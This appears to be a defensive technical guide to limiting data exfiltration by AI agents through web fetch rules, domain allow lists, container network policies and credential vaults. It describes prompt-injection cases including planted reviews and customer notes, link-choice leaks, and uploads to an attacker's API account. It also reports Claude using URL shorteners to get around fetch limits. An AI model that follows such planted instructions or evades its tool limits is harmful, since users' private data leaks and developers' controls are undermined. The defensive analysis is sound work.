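An allow list can exclude information that users need. For example, a traveler may ask about an airport strike when no airport or news site is on the list. The search then returns little or nothing, and the model might answer from older knowledge without mentioning that it found no current source. The application should count empty search results and tell the user when a search has failed. The counts help the developer decide which domains to add, and adding domains is safer than removing the whole list after a few complaints.

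Developers need to check who can publish on each domain they add to an allow list. Allowing `github.com` lets in public issues, which anyone can write and which are the kind of text used in the attack on GitHub's MCP server. Shared hosting is riskier because allowing a domain also allows its subdomains. GitHub hosts users' websites on subdomains of `github.io`, so a developer who allows `github.io` for one project's site also lets the fetch tool contact an attacker's site there. Listing only the project's subdomain avoids this.

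Anthropic's web search can also filter by path, for example to limit results to one project's documentation on a large site, but its web fetch can't. If an agent that handles private data needs one page from a site full of strangers' posts, the developer's own code can download the page, remove the comments, and pass the rest to the model.

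## Limits on which URLs a fetch tool may open

Domain lists have to be set up, but Anthropic's web fetch tool also has a built-in rule that needs no setup. The model can open a URL only if that URL has already appeared in certain parts of the conversation. This stops the simplest way of stealing data through a fetch, but a developer showed in July 2026 that the version in Claude's chat product had a gap.

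### How opening a page sends data

To open a page, a fetch tool has to send the server the address it wants, and that address can contain any text:

```text
https://tours.example/log?code=481920
```

The first part, `tours.example`, determines which server receives the request. The rest is text for that server, in this case a password reset code. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server receives the address before it can reply with an error. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so an attacker only has to read the log.

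A provider can't ban addresses like this one, because ordinary sites use the same format for search terms, dates and page numbers. Scanning addresses for secrets is also unreliable, because an attacker can plant an instruction for the model to reverse the code or disguise it another way, and the scanner would have to recognize every variation.

### Anthropic's rule, with two requests

Anthropic described the rule in its API documentation when Claude Opus 4.6 was current. The tool could open URLs from three sources:

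- user messages
- results of tools that the developer's application runs
- results of earlier web searches and fetches

The fetch tool could not open URLs that the model had made up or that came from a hosted container. The container exclusion makes sense because code can print any text, so without it the model could write a short program that puts a secret into a web address, then fetch the resulting URL.

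Suppose the user of the travel assistant writes, "Check the cancellation terms at https://hotel.example/terms." The model calls the fetch tool with that address. Because the address appears in the user's message, the tool opens the page unless a domain list blocks it. The page's text, including a planted guest review, enters the context.

The review tells assistants to add the user's latest reset code to the end of `https://tours.example/log?code=` and open the result. The model has already read the user's mail, so it knows the code and requests the full address. The review supplied only the first part of that address, and the complete version has not appeared anywhere in the conversation. The tool refuses, so the attacker's server receives nothing. The application would see a result like this:

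```json
{
  "type": "web_fetch_tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "srvtoolu_204",
  "content": {
    "type": "web_fetch_tool_error",
    "error_code": "url_not_allowed"
  }
}
```

The API sends the `url_not_allowed` error inside a successful response, with HTTP status 200, so a monitoring system that counts only failed requests will miss it. The API returns the same error for pages that a domain list blocks. In an agent without a domain list, the error probably means the model tried an address it had composed itself, which is worth logging.

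Most of those errors will have innocent causes. For example, a model may guess that a hotel's cancellation terms are at `hotel.example/cancellation`, and the tool will reject the URL even if the guess is right. The model then has to find the page through a search. If the developer knows which page the agent needs, the application can include the page's full URL in the user message.

### Willison's assessment

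Simon Willison reviewed the rule on the day Anthropic released the tool and considered its ban on URLs constructed by the model the most protective part (*Claude API*, 2025). Attackers commonly tell the model to collect private data, encode it in a URL and fetch that URL. The ban blocks the fetch even if the model tries to follow the instructions.

His main objection is that the API treats everything in a user message as coming from the user, even though applications often paste other people's text into one. If the travel assistant's developer inserts each incoming email into a user message, the tool is allowed to open any link that a stranger puts in an email. The results of developer-run tools have the same problem, because a function that reads mail or customer reviews also returns text from strangers.

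The attacker doesn't know the reset code, so a link written in advance can't contain it. But opening the link can bring the attacker's page, with further instructions, into the model's context. The attacker could also supply several links, and the model's choice among them could reveal something about the user.

Developer-run tools can also let the fetch tool open an address that the model composed. For example, a note-taking function might return the text it has just saved. If the model saves a note containing such an address, the address comes back in a tool result, and under the rule as Anthropic described it, the fetch tool could then open it. The same applies to a shell that the developer hosts, since the exclusion covers only Anthropic's containers. A developer can reduce this risk by having such functions return a short confirmation instead of the model's text.

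Willison considers a strict domain allow list a much stronger protection. If the list contained only `hotel.example`, the tool would refuse to open the attacker's page no matter how its address entered the conversation. He adds that the allowed domains must offer no way to pass data to an attacker, and that finding such domains is "a tricky proposition".

### Paul's finding in the Claude app

In July 2026, AI developer Ayush Paul reported in *The Memory Heist* (2026) that a website could extract personal details from Claude's chat product, claude.ai. Paul chose the ordinary assistant because it combines web access with a memory of its user. Every new chat includes a summary of the user's recent conversations, and the assistant can also search the full history.

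When Paul asked Claude to open an address on his own server with his name added to the URL, the tool blocked the request, as the basic rule required. But the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, so that Claude could navigate a website.

This provision doesn't account for the private information a model can reveal by choosing which link to follow, even when it didn't write the links. An attacker who runs the website controls which links are available and sees which ones the model opens. Paul's site used this, together with a false explanation of why it needed to identify the user, to obtain the user's name, employer and home town, all through addresses that the provision allowed.

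Paul's test exposed only his own data. A real attack could do more harm because the memory may hold work secrets, health problems or the answers to security questions. The attack also depended on Claude accepting the site's explanation. Paul reports that several cruder attempts failed because Claude treated them as suspicious, so the model's judgment gave some protection until he found a better story.

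According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally and did not pay Paul a reward. It then removed the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. The fix closes this gap but makes browsing less convenient for users, since the assistant now needs a search or a pasted address to reach the next page of a site.

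### Whether the API tool had the same gap

Paul tested the chat product, not the API, but according to Anthropic's API documentation from before his report, the API tool could also open URLs from earlier fetch results. As documented, the API tool had the same weakness, although a model with different instructions might have been harder or easier to deceive.

The data at risk would also be different. An API request doesn't include a user's claude.ai memory, but it may include mail, payment records or other data the developer has put into the context, and for some applications exposing that data would be worse.

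It is unclear whether Anthropic has made the same change to the API tool. The rule that took effect in Claude Managed Agents on October 7, 2026, accepts addresses that have already appeared in the session, and a link on a fetched page seems to qualify. A developer can test either service by putting two pages on their own site, with a link from the first to the second, then giving the agent only the first address and asking it to read both pages. If the server's log shows a request for the second page, the tool still follows links.

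### What Anthropic's other measures limit

Anthropic warned in the same documentation that the rule leaves some risk, and suggested three further measures.

**Turning the tool off** is the most complete of them, because the model then can't use a fetch to send data or read hostile pages. Developers choose the tools for each request, so they can turn fetch off for some requests and leave it on for others. The travel assistant could fetch the hotel's terms in one request that contains no mail, then compare them with the booking in another request that has no fetch tool. The planted review might still reach the second request and distort the answer, but the model couldn't use web fetch to send the reset code anywhere.

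**Capping the number of fetches** with `max_uses` limits how much data can leave. The tool had no default cap in that edition of the documentation, so a developer who wants one has to set it. Once the model reaches the cap, further fetches return `max_uses_exceeded`.

A cap does little to protect short secrets. If the model chooses among *n* permitted addresses on each of *k* fetches, the sequence can distinguish up to *n*ᵏ possibilities. With 100 addresses and three fetches, that is

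100³ = 1,000,000,

which is exactly the number of six-digit reset codes. Five fetches would be far too few to copy out a long contract this way, but enough for a code, a surname or the answer to a yes-or-no question about someone's health.

If the cap is one and the user supplies the address, opening the hotel's page uses up the only fetch, so the model can't open anything else in that request after it reads the planted review. But this doesn't help if the hostile instruction was already in the context, for example in an email. The cap also applies to each request separately, so an application that sends ten requests in a conversation presumably allows ten fetches.

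**Restricting domains** limits who can receive the data. A page must also pass the URL rule, which prevents the model from adding private text to an address even on a permitted domain.

The tool also rejects URLs longer than 250 characters, with the error `url_too_long`. This reduces how much data one URL can carry but still leaves plenty of room for a name and a reset code. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), these were limits on URL length. Anthropic classes this as unintended model behavior, so a developer shouldn't assume that only an attacker would try to evade such a limit.

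The similarly named `max_content_tokens` setting shortens the text that comes back from a page. By then the address has already reached the server, so the setting doesn't limit leakage.

### OpenAI's public index, and Google

OpenAI uses a different test in ChatGPT, according to its January 2026 post. An independent crawler records public URLs without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically opens a URL, the system checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact URL. A recorded URL is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the URL hasn't been recorded, the system has the agent try another website or warns the user before opening the link.

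OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it insufficient, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. It also expected a strict list to produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the safeguard Safe Url and says the warning can show the user what information would be sent out. Safe Url also covers searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent, whereas Anthropic's URL rule applies only to fetches and so can't stop a model from putting a customer's name in a search query.

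The two companies' rules treat some addresses differently:

| Address the model wants to open | Anthropic's API, by its documentation from before Paul's report | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| One that the user typed | Opens | Probably opens |
| A public article that hasn't come up in the conversation | Refused | Opens if the index contains it |
| A link on a fetched page that is missing from OpenAI's index | Opens | Warning, or another website |
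| A new address containing private data | Refused | Warning, or another website |

The first ChatGPT entry is only probable because it is based on an outside researcher's understanding, given in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Paul exploited the case in the third row. OpenAI's index would be a better defense against links that a site creates during the attack, since the crawler is unlikely to have seen them.

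Even with the index, a model can leak information through which old, public URLs it opens, and Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this kind of leak. The post suggests preventing an agent from opening the same URL twice in a session, or answering repeat requests from a stored copy. Either would reduce how much an attacker could learn, but wouldn't stop the leak entirely.

OpenAI describes the safeguard for ChatGPT and "agentic experiences", but that description doesn't commit it to providing the same protection to developers who use its APIs. Embrace The Red found that an earlier version of the URL check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

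Google Cloud's "URLs for context" setting is a configured list, not a rule about where a URL came from. The Gemini API's tool for reading URLs needs its own test of whether it accepts URLs that the model has constructed. A developer can give the model the address of a server they control and, separately, a harmless word such as "blue", then ask it to open the address with the word added. If the request reaches the server, the tool accepts constructed URLs. The same test works with OpenAI's APIs.

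### A built-in rule compared with an optional list

Unlike an optional list, Anthropic's rule protects developers who have never thought about data exfiltration. It also suits agents that need the open web. A research assistant may have to read hundreds of sites that nobody could list in advance, and the rule still prevents it from adding a client's name to any of their URLs.

A built-in rule is also easier to repair. When Anthropic closed the gap that Paul reported, claude.ai users didn't have to change a setting. If each user had kept their own list, many would never have updated it. But developers depend on Anthropic to choose the rule and to tell them when it changes. They can add a domain list, but the documented settings don't let them accept URLs only from user messages. That option would suit an application that never puts strangers' text in those messages.

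The rule doesn't check what a page contains, so the planted review can still cause the model to misquote the hotel's terms or misuse another tool. It also applies only to web fetch, so if the agent has a hosted container with open network access, the model can run a command there to request the same address that the fetch tool blocked.

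## Network access and credentials in hosted code containers

Code in a hosted container can bypass the fetch tool's limits, so the container needs its own network rules. As of late 2026, default access ranges from none to nearly the whole internet, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have products at both ends of that range.

Suppose the online shop wants a monthly report on its refunds. The agent receives `payments.csv`, an export of the month's payments, and converts foreign amounts to euros with exchange rates from `api.rates.example`. The export includes notes that customers typed at checkout, and one note contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to send the file to `tours.example`. The agent needs only `api.rates.example` for the report, so a good network rule lets the container reach only that host.

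### Containers in OpenAI's Responses API

According to OpenAI's *Shell*, hosted containers in the Responses API have no outbound network access by default. To enable it, an administrator must set up an allow list for the organization in the dashboard, and the developer must add a `network_policy` to the request. The policy can only narrow the administrator's list.

The shop's administrator has allowed `api.rates.example` and two hosts that serve Python packages, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. The developer sends this request, with the payments file attached separately:

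```json
{
  "model": "gpt-5.5",
  "input": "Total this month's refunds in euros at today's exchange rates.",
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "shell",
      "environment": {
        "type": "container_auto",
        "network_policy": {
          "type": "allowlist",
          "allowed_domains": ["api.rates.example"]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The only domain in the request is on the organization's list, so the API accepts the request and starts a container that can reach `api.rates.example`. The model's script downloads the rates and writes the report. If the model also follows the customer's note, the connection to `tours.example` fails. Installing a Python package also fails because the developer left the package hosts out of the request, even though the organization permits them.

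A colleague then adds `github.com` to `allowed_domains` to download a formatting script. The organization's list doesn't include that domain, so the whole request fails instead of continuing with the other domains.

| Organization's list | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three domains | No `network_policy` | Runs without network access |
| Three domains | `api.rates.example` | Runs, and the container can reach that domain |
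| Three domains | `api.rates.example` and `github.com` | Fails |
| No domains | `api.rates.example` | Fails |

The colleague therefore learns of the mismatch immediately, rather than when a script breaks halfway through the report. The same rule also means that if an administrator removes a domain after a security incident, every request that still lists it will fail, including requests that would never have contacted it.

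The API returns each command in a `shell_call` item and its output in a `shell_call_output` item. OpenAI recommends reviewing both and recording which hosts each session contacts. The commands alone aren't enough to identify those hosts, since `python report.py` doesn't show the addresses inside the script.

The developer can also split the report into two requests, as with the travel assistant's mail. The first request uses a container that downloads the exchange rates but has no access to the payments file. The second uses a container that has both the rates and the file but no network policy.

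### OpenAI's Agents API

The default in OpenAI's managed agent service is the opposite. OpenAI calls the containers there sandboxes, and a developer sets `network.access` to one of three values:

- `enabled` permits outbound access and is the default, unless the session inherits a policy from a template.
- `disabled` blocks outbound access.
- `restricted` permits only the hosts in `allowed_domains`.

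If the shop moved its report to this service and left out the network setting, the script would still run and get its exchange rates, but the container could now reach `tours.example` as well.

OpenAI's sample for the service, which adds up a column of numbers, is stricter than the default. It sets `network.access` to `disabled`, so a developer who copies it gets a container with no network access. The sample code for MCP approvals, by contrast, was less strict than the default.

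Restricted mode accepts 1 to 100 exact host names, without wildcards, protocols, paths or ports. Each subdomain and redirect destination needs its own entry. If `api.rates.example` starts redirecting to `cdn.rates.example`, the download will fail until the developer adds the second host. Because the list needs at least one entry, an empty list should produce an error, whereas the effect of an empty list in web search is uncertain.

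A developer can test the rule at the start of each session with setup commands, which run before the agent does. If a setup command exits with an error, the agent does not start:

```json
{
  "environment": {
    "type": "openai_hosted",
    "network": {
      "access": "restricted",
      "allowed_domains": ["api.rates.example"]
    },
    "setup_commands": [
      { "command": "curl -sf --max-time 10 https://api.rates.example/today" },
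      { "command": "! curl -sf --max-time 10 https://example.com" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first command must reach the permitted host. The exclamation mark reverses the second command's result, so setup fails if the container can reach `example.com`. This assumes that OpenAI already applies the network policy during setup. If it doesn't, the second command will stop every session, so the developer will notice at once.

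**Templates** save an environment's configuration for reuse. A session that names a template inherits any settings it doesn't specify, and it cannot broaden the template's network policy. If the shop saved a template that permits only `api.rates.example`, a developer could turn off network access for a session but could not add `github.com`. A template resembles the organization's list in the Responses API, except that it constrains only the sessions that use it, so a developer who creates a session without the template gets open access.

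**Local MCP servers** can require `enabled` network access. A stdio server is an MCP server that runs as a process inside the container and exchanges messages with the agent through standard input and output. OpenAI doesn't support `disabled` or `restricted` access for these servers in its hosted containers. If the shop put its customer lookup on a stdio server, the container would need `enabled` access even if the lookup only read a local file. The container also couldn't use the restrictive template.

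The shop can instead run the lookup on its own servers and have OpenAI connect to it as a remote MCP server, or offer the lookup as a function that the application runs. OpenAI's sample server can also run over HTTP inside the container, and OpenAI states the network requirement only for stdio. A quick test would show whether the HTTP version works with restricted access.

### Claude Managed Agents

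In Anthropic's managed service, environments created through the API have unrestricted networking by default, while sandboxes that Anthropic provisions through Claude Studio have limited networking by default, according to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*. Yet Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* advises developers to use limited networking unless the agent must reach sites they can't list in advance.

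This difference can mislead a team that tries an agent in Claude Studio and later creates its production environment through the API. The new environment permits more than the limited default, so everything that worked before will still work, and the team will see no error indicating that its agent can now contact almost any server.

An "unrestricted" container still can't reach hosts on Anthropic's general safety block list, but that list isn't meant to stop an attacker from receiving the shop's data at a new domain. Anthropic warns that code in an unrestricted container can post data, submit forms and call APIs, and that `bash` commands run without pausing for approval under the default `always_allow` policy.

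Anthropic also cautions against relying on the model's own behavior for security. Its *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, little marked it as an attack. A network rule would have blocked the transfer regardless of who requested it.

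An environment for the refund report would look like this:

```yaml
name: refund-report
config:
  type: cloud
  networking:
    type: limited
    allowed_hosts:
      - api.rates.example
```

If the developer wrote only `type: limited`, the container could reach no hosts. Files, memory stores and GitHub repositories attached to the session would stay available, so an agent that works on one repository may not need access to GitHub's website. When the container tries to reach a forbidden host on the usual web ports, it receives a 403 error that names the host. An error naming `tours.example` during a refund report is a good reason to review that session.

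Anthropic doesn't version environments. If a developer adds a host to an environment's list on Monday and removes it on Wednesday, the service keeps no record of which list Tuesday's session used. Anthropic suggests that teams keep their own record if they change environments often. Storing the configuration file with the application's code would provide one.

#### How the host list affects web tools

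Since October 7, 2026, `allowed_hosts` has also applied to web search and web fetch when networking is limited, although both tools run outside the container. The other exceptions open hosts only to the container:

| Networking setting | Opened to the container | Opened to web search and web fetch |
|---|---|---|
| A host in `allowed_hosts` | That host | The same host |
| `allow_package_managers: true` | Package registries and code hosts | Nothing |
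| `allow_mcp_servers: true` | The agent's MCP servers | Nothing |
| `type: unrestricted` | Almost everything | No limit from the environment |

If the web tools return nothing because the host list is empty, adding the sites the agent needs to read fixes the problem but also makes those sites reachable from the container. For example, if the travel assistant's developer adds `hotel.example` for the fetch tool, a shell command can also submit the hotel's booking form. The fetch tool's built-in URL rule doesn't restrict the container. If the assistant only needs to read pages, the developer should disable `bash`.

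Entries in `allowed_hosts` also follow different rules from the domain lists on individual web tools. In `allowed_hosts`, `hotel.example` matches only that exact host, whereas in the Messages API's web tool lists it also covers subdomains. The wildcard `*.hotel.example`, which those lists reject, matches the subdomains but not `hotel.example` itself, so covering the whole site takes both entries. If a developer copies only `hotel.example` from a fetch tool's list into `allowed_hosts`, pages on `help.hotel.example` will stop opening.

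For search, Anthropic suggests also adding the sites to the tool's own `allowed_domains`. The host list only removes unlisted sites from the results, while the tool's list directs the search to the chosen sites.

Anthropic's desktop products may work differently. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that web search and web fetch bypass the network controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work.

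#### Exceptions for packages and MCP servers

The `allow_package_managers` setting is off by default, but it must be on in any environment that lists packages to install. Otherwise the API rejects the configuration with a 400 error, even if `allowed_hosts` includes the right registry.

A developer who uses the setting to install one Python library also gives the container access to every other host on Anthropic's list. The published list has 36 hosts, including ones that serve packages for Python, Node.js, Rust, Go, Java, Ruby, PHP and Ubuntu. It also includes GitHub and its API, GitLab, Bitbucket and several container registries. Anthropic can change the list.

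Sometimes the developer can avoid this. One of Anthropic's samples installs `pandas` and `numpy`, two common data libraries, but Anthropic's containers already include both, so the refund report could use them without listing any packages.

`allow_mcp_servers` lets the container reach the agent's MCP servers. When it is off, the API rejects a new session if the agent, or any agent it can delegate work to, declares a server whose host is not in `allowed_hosts`.

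Opening MCP server addresses to the container may weaken an approval policy. Suppose a server accepts calls without a credential, and its tools are set to `always_ask`. Code in the container might contact the server directly through `bash`, and if `bash` is set to `always_allow`, that command runs without asking for approval. A server that requires a credential should reject the call, as long as the credential isn't in the container.

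### Pluto Security's tests

In April 2026, Pluto Security, a security vendor, examined the network controls of Claude Managed Agents from inside a session. It created a limited environment with one permitted host, `api.github.com`. The container held an access token for the proxy that carries its outbound traffic, and this token listed six further hosts:

- Anthropic's API and a staging version of it
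- an internal Anthropic registry for software packages
- the error-reporting service Sentry
- two addresses for managing product features

None of the six appeared in the configuration that the API returned to Pluto. The vendor says the container needs them to run the platform. Pluto found them in the token and doesn't report sending data to any of them, so the test shows that the proxy appeared to permit traffic to them but doesn't demonstrate a data leak.

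Anthropic's current guide doesn't mention the six hosts and says that limited networking allows no hosts when no other fields are set. Anthropic may have removed the extra hosts since April, or the guide may omit them. To check, a developer can start a limited environment with an empty list of allowed hosts and request `https://api.anthropic.com` from inside it. A 403 error naming the host as blocked would mean the old exception no longer applies to that address.

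Pluto also tried to get around the proxy by removing the proxy settings, connecting directly to public addresses, and contacting the internal address from which cloud machines often obtain credentials. Every attempt failed. These results support Anthropic's basic design, although they come from a single vendor and an early beta.

Any process in the container can also read the token. Pluto found that the token didn't work when copied to a second container, but an attacker could still use a planted instruction to learn which hosts the container may contact. The vendor recommends a token that doesn't reveal those hosts.

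In a companion guide, Pluto Security objected that an organization could not set a network baseline for all its environments, so each developer had to choose the right mode separately. It advises reviewing these configurations as carefully as other production code. Anthropic's current environment guide still describes network settings only for individual environments, whereas the Responses API has an organization-wide list.

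Its own sample shows why such review matters. It places `networking` beside `config` and writes a permitted host as `https://api.github.com`, but Anthropic's current format puts `networking` inside `config` and forbids the `https://`. If software ignored the misplaced setting, the environment would keep its unrestricted default. After creating an environment, a developer should retrieve it and check that the returned configuration has `type: limited`.

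### Other code tools

The code tools for single model requests are generally more closed than the managed services.

**Anthropic's Messages API** has the strictest documented rule. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* states that the container has no internet access, and it describes no setting to change this. The model can use only the libraries already installed. Newer versions support programmatic tool calling, which sometimes lets code in the container call the request's other tools. If those include a function for sending mail, the code might use it to send data out.

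**Microsoft's hosted shell** also has no outbound access, according to Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API*. The tool closely resembles OpenAI's and even uses the same field names, but Microsoft describes no network policy. A team that moves the refund report there should therefore expect its download of exchange rates to stop working. The application would have to fetch the rates and pass them in.

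Google's Gemini API guide, *Code execution*, says that code can run for at most 30 seconds and that developers can't install their own libraries. It has no explicit rule about network access, and the library restriction shouldn't count as evidence that the network is closed. Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, which covers a separate service, says that the sandbox has no network access.

Schmid reports in *Gemini Managed Agents* that Google's managed agents have unrestricted outbound network access by default, with an optional allow list. The samples in Google's *Environments in managed agents* are consistent with this. They start a new environment without network rules, then ask the agent to install Python packages and copy a repository from GitHub.

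| Service | Network access by default | Available change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API | None | Allow list, within the organization's list |
| OpenAI Agents API | Open | Allow list or no access |
| Claude Managed Agents, through the API | Open, except for a safety block list | Limited networking |
| Claude Managed Agents, through Claude Studio | Limited | Depends on the environment's settings |
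| Anthropic's code execution tool | None | None described |
| Microsoft's hosted shell | None | None described |
| Gemini API code execution | Not stated | None described |
| Google Cloud Code Execution | None | None described |
| Gemini managed agents | Open, according to Schmid | Allow list |

### What a permitted host will accept

A host list limits which servers the container can contact, but not what it does there. A developer may allow `github.com` so that a script can download code, but GitHub also accepts new code, comments and issues from anyone with an account. A planted instruction can include credentials for an attacker's account, so removing the shop's own GitHub password from the container doesn't prevent the container from posting to GitHub.

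A host list that lets a container download packages from a registry may also let it upload them. The npm registry for JavaScript accepts new packages at the same host that serves existing ones. Python's registry uses a separate host for uploads, so an exact host list can permit downloads alone. Developers have to check which hosts each service uses for uploads.

Claude's code tool in the claude.ai chat product had a default network setting called "Package managers only", but its short list of allowed domains also included `api.anthropic.com`, Anthropic's own API. Security researcher Johann Rehberger documented this in October 2025 in *Claude Pirate*, published on his blog Embrace The Red.

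Anthropic's API stores files for many customers. The network control checked that a request was going to Anthropic, but not whose account would receive the file. A hostile document could therefore lead Claude to upload a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account while connecting only to hosts that Anthropic had deliberately allowed.

Rehberger reported the fault on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, but on October 30 it confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and that it had mishandled the report. Rehberger suggested that the container be allowed to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

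A few months later, PromptArmor, another security company, found that the same design let files leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's API, as Willison (2026) reported on January 14 in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic later conceded that its isolation had worked as built and the data still got out. The company had thought of the allow list as a filter on destinations, but now calls it a "capability grant" because it opens every function available at a permitted domain.

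Anthropic's fix for Cowork resembles Rehberger's suggestion. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the session token issued to that machine, so requests with someone else's key are blocked. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those of other API customers.

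InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) covered the change in July. Anthropic describes the fix for Cowork but doesn't say whether it made the same change to the code tool that Rehberger tested. The same question applies to Managed Agents if the staging and production APIs from Pluto's token are still reachable there.

Anthropic uses a more precise control than a list of allowed hosts for Git, the system developers use to store and share versions of code. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy examines each Git operation before adding the real GitHub credential, according to InfoQ (2025). For example, it checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the task. A host list would allow a push to any branch or repository the credential covers.

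A developer can build something similar for a hosted container. The shop could run a small service at `downloads.shop.example` that returns a few approved files and accepts no uploads. The container's allow list would then contain only that service instead of `github.com`. This takes more work than adding a domain, but it may be worthwhile for an agent that handles payment records. A simpler choice is to download the files beforehand and attach them to the session.

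Even a service with no upload function can receive data in the URLs that code requests. The shop therefore has to trust the operator of `api.rates.example` or run the download separately from the payments data, as in the earlier two-container design.

### Keeping secrets out of the container

If the exchange-rate service requires a key, the simplest method is to put the key in an environment variable, a named value that any program in the container can read. That includes a script the model writes when following a planted instruction.

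OpenAI's `domain_secrets` setting avoids this in the Responses API. The developer adds the key to the network policy and names the domain that should receive it:

```json
{
  "network_policy": {
    "type": "allowlist",
    "allowed_domains": ["api.rates.example"],
    "domain_secrets": [
      {
        "domain": "api.rates.example",
        "name": "RATES_KEY",
        "value": "the-real-key"
      }
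    ]
  }
}
```

Inside the container, `$RATES_KEY` is a placeholder. The model writes a command that puts it in the request's authorization header. A separate component, which OpenAI calls a sidecar, replaces the placeholder with the real key when the request goes to `api.rates.example`. If a script sends the same header to another permitted host, the sidecar should leave the placeholder as it is. A planted instruction to print every key in the container would produce only placeholders.

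OpenAI says that a secret's raw value doesn't remain on its API servers or appear in anything the model can see. OpenAI's sample sends a dummy secret to `httpbin.org/headers`, a public test service that returns whatever headers it receives. Unless the sidecar also removes secrets from replies, the raw value would come back into the container. OpenAI's statement suggests that the sidecar does remove them, but the guide doesn't describe that step. A developer can check this by running the sample with its dummy value. The same problem could arise with real services, since some repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

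#### Vaults

A vault stores credentials on the provider's side for use in several sessions. According to Pluto Security, a developer using Claude Managed Agents saves a credential through the API and passes the vault's identifier when creating a session. When the agent calls an MCP server, a proxy outside the container finds the credential for that server's address and adds it to the request. The API never returns the saved value, and the container never receives it. Pluto considered this the service's strongest security property.

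Pluto warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can use that workspace's vaults. A company that wants to keep its payment credentials away from its own research team should therefore use separate workspaces.

OpenAI's Agents API also has vaults, but for MCP they work only with HTTP connections that OpenAI makes from its own servers. If a connection starts in the container, the developer has to supply the credential another way, and OpenAI recommends a trusted proxy when the agent's code must not be able to read it. Credentials for a stdio server go into environment variables, where the code can read them. Hosted stdio servers also require open network access, so the code can send those credentials anywhere.

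Google's managed agents use a similar method, according to Schmid. Their proxy adds credentials to requests as headers, so the credentials stay outside the sandbox.

| Where the developer puts a secret | Can code in the container read it? |
|---|---|
| `domain_secrets` in the Responses API | No, only a placeholder |
| A vault in Claude Managed Agents | No |
| A vault in the Agents API | No |
| An environment variable | Yes |
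| A file supplied to the container | Yes |

Pluto found that the agent could also see credentials in its system prompt. An agent with this access can copy the credentials into a script.

#### Misuse of the permitted service

These methods protect the secret, but they don't stop the agent from using it at the service the developer supplied it for. Suppose the shop lets the container contact its payment company directly and puts a key with full access in `domain_secrets`. A planted instruction could then lead the model to write a script that refunds every payment in the export. The script would contain only a placeholder, but the sidecar would insert the real key into each refund request because the payment company is an approved destination.

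Setting `create_refund` to wait for a manager wouldn't help, because MCP approvals don't cover the shell tool.

As with the MCP connection, a read-only key is the better protection. If the payment company doesn't issue one, the shop can export the payments itself and give the container only the file.
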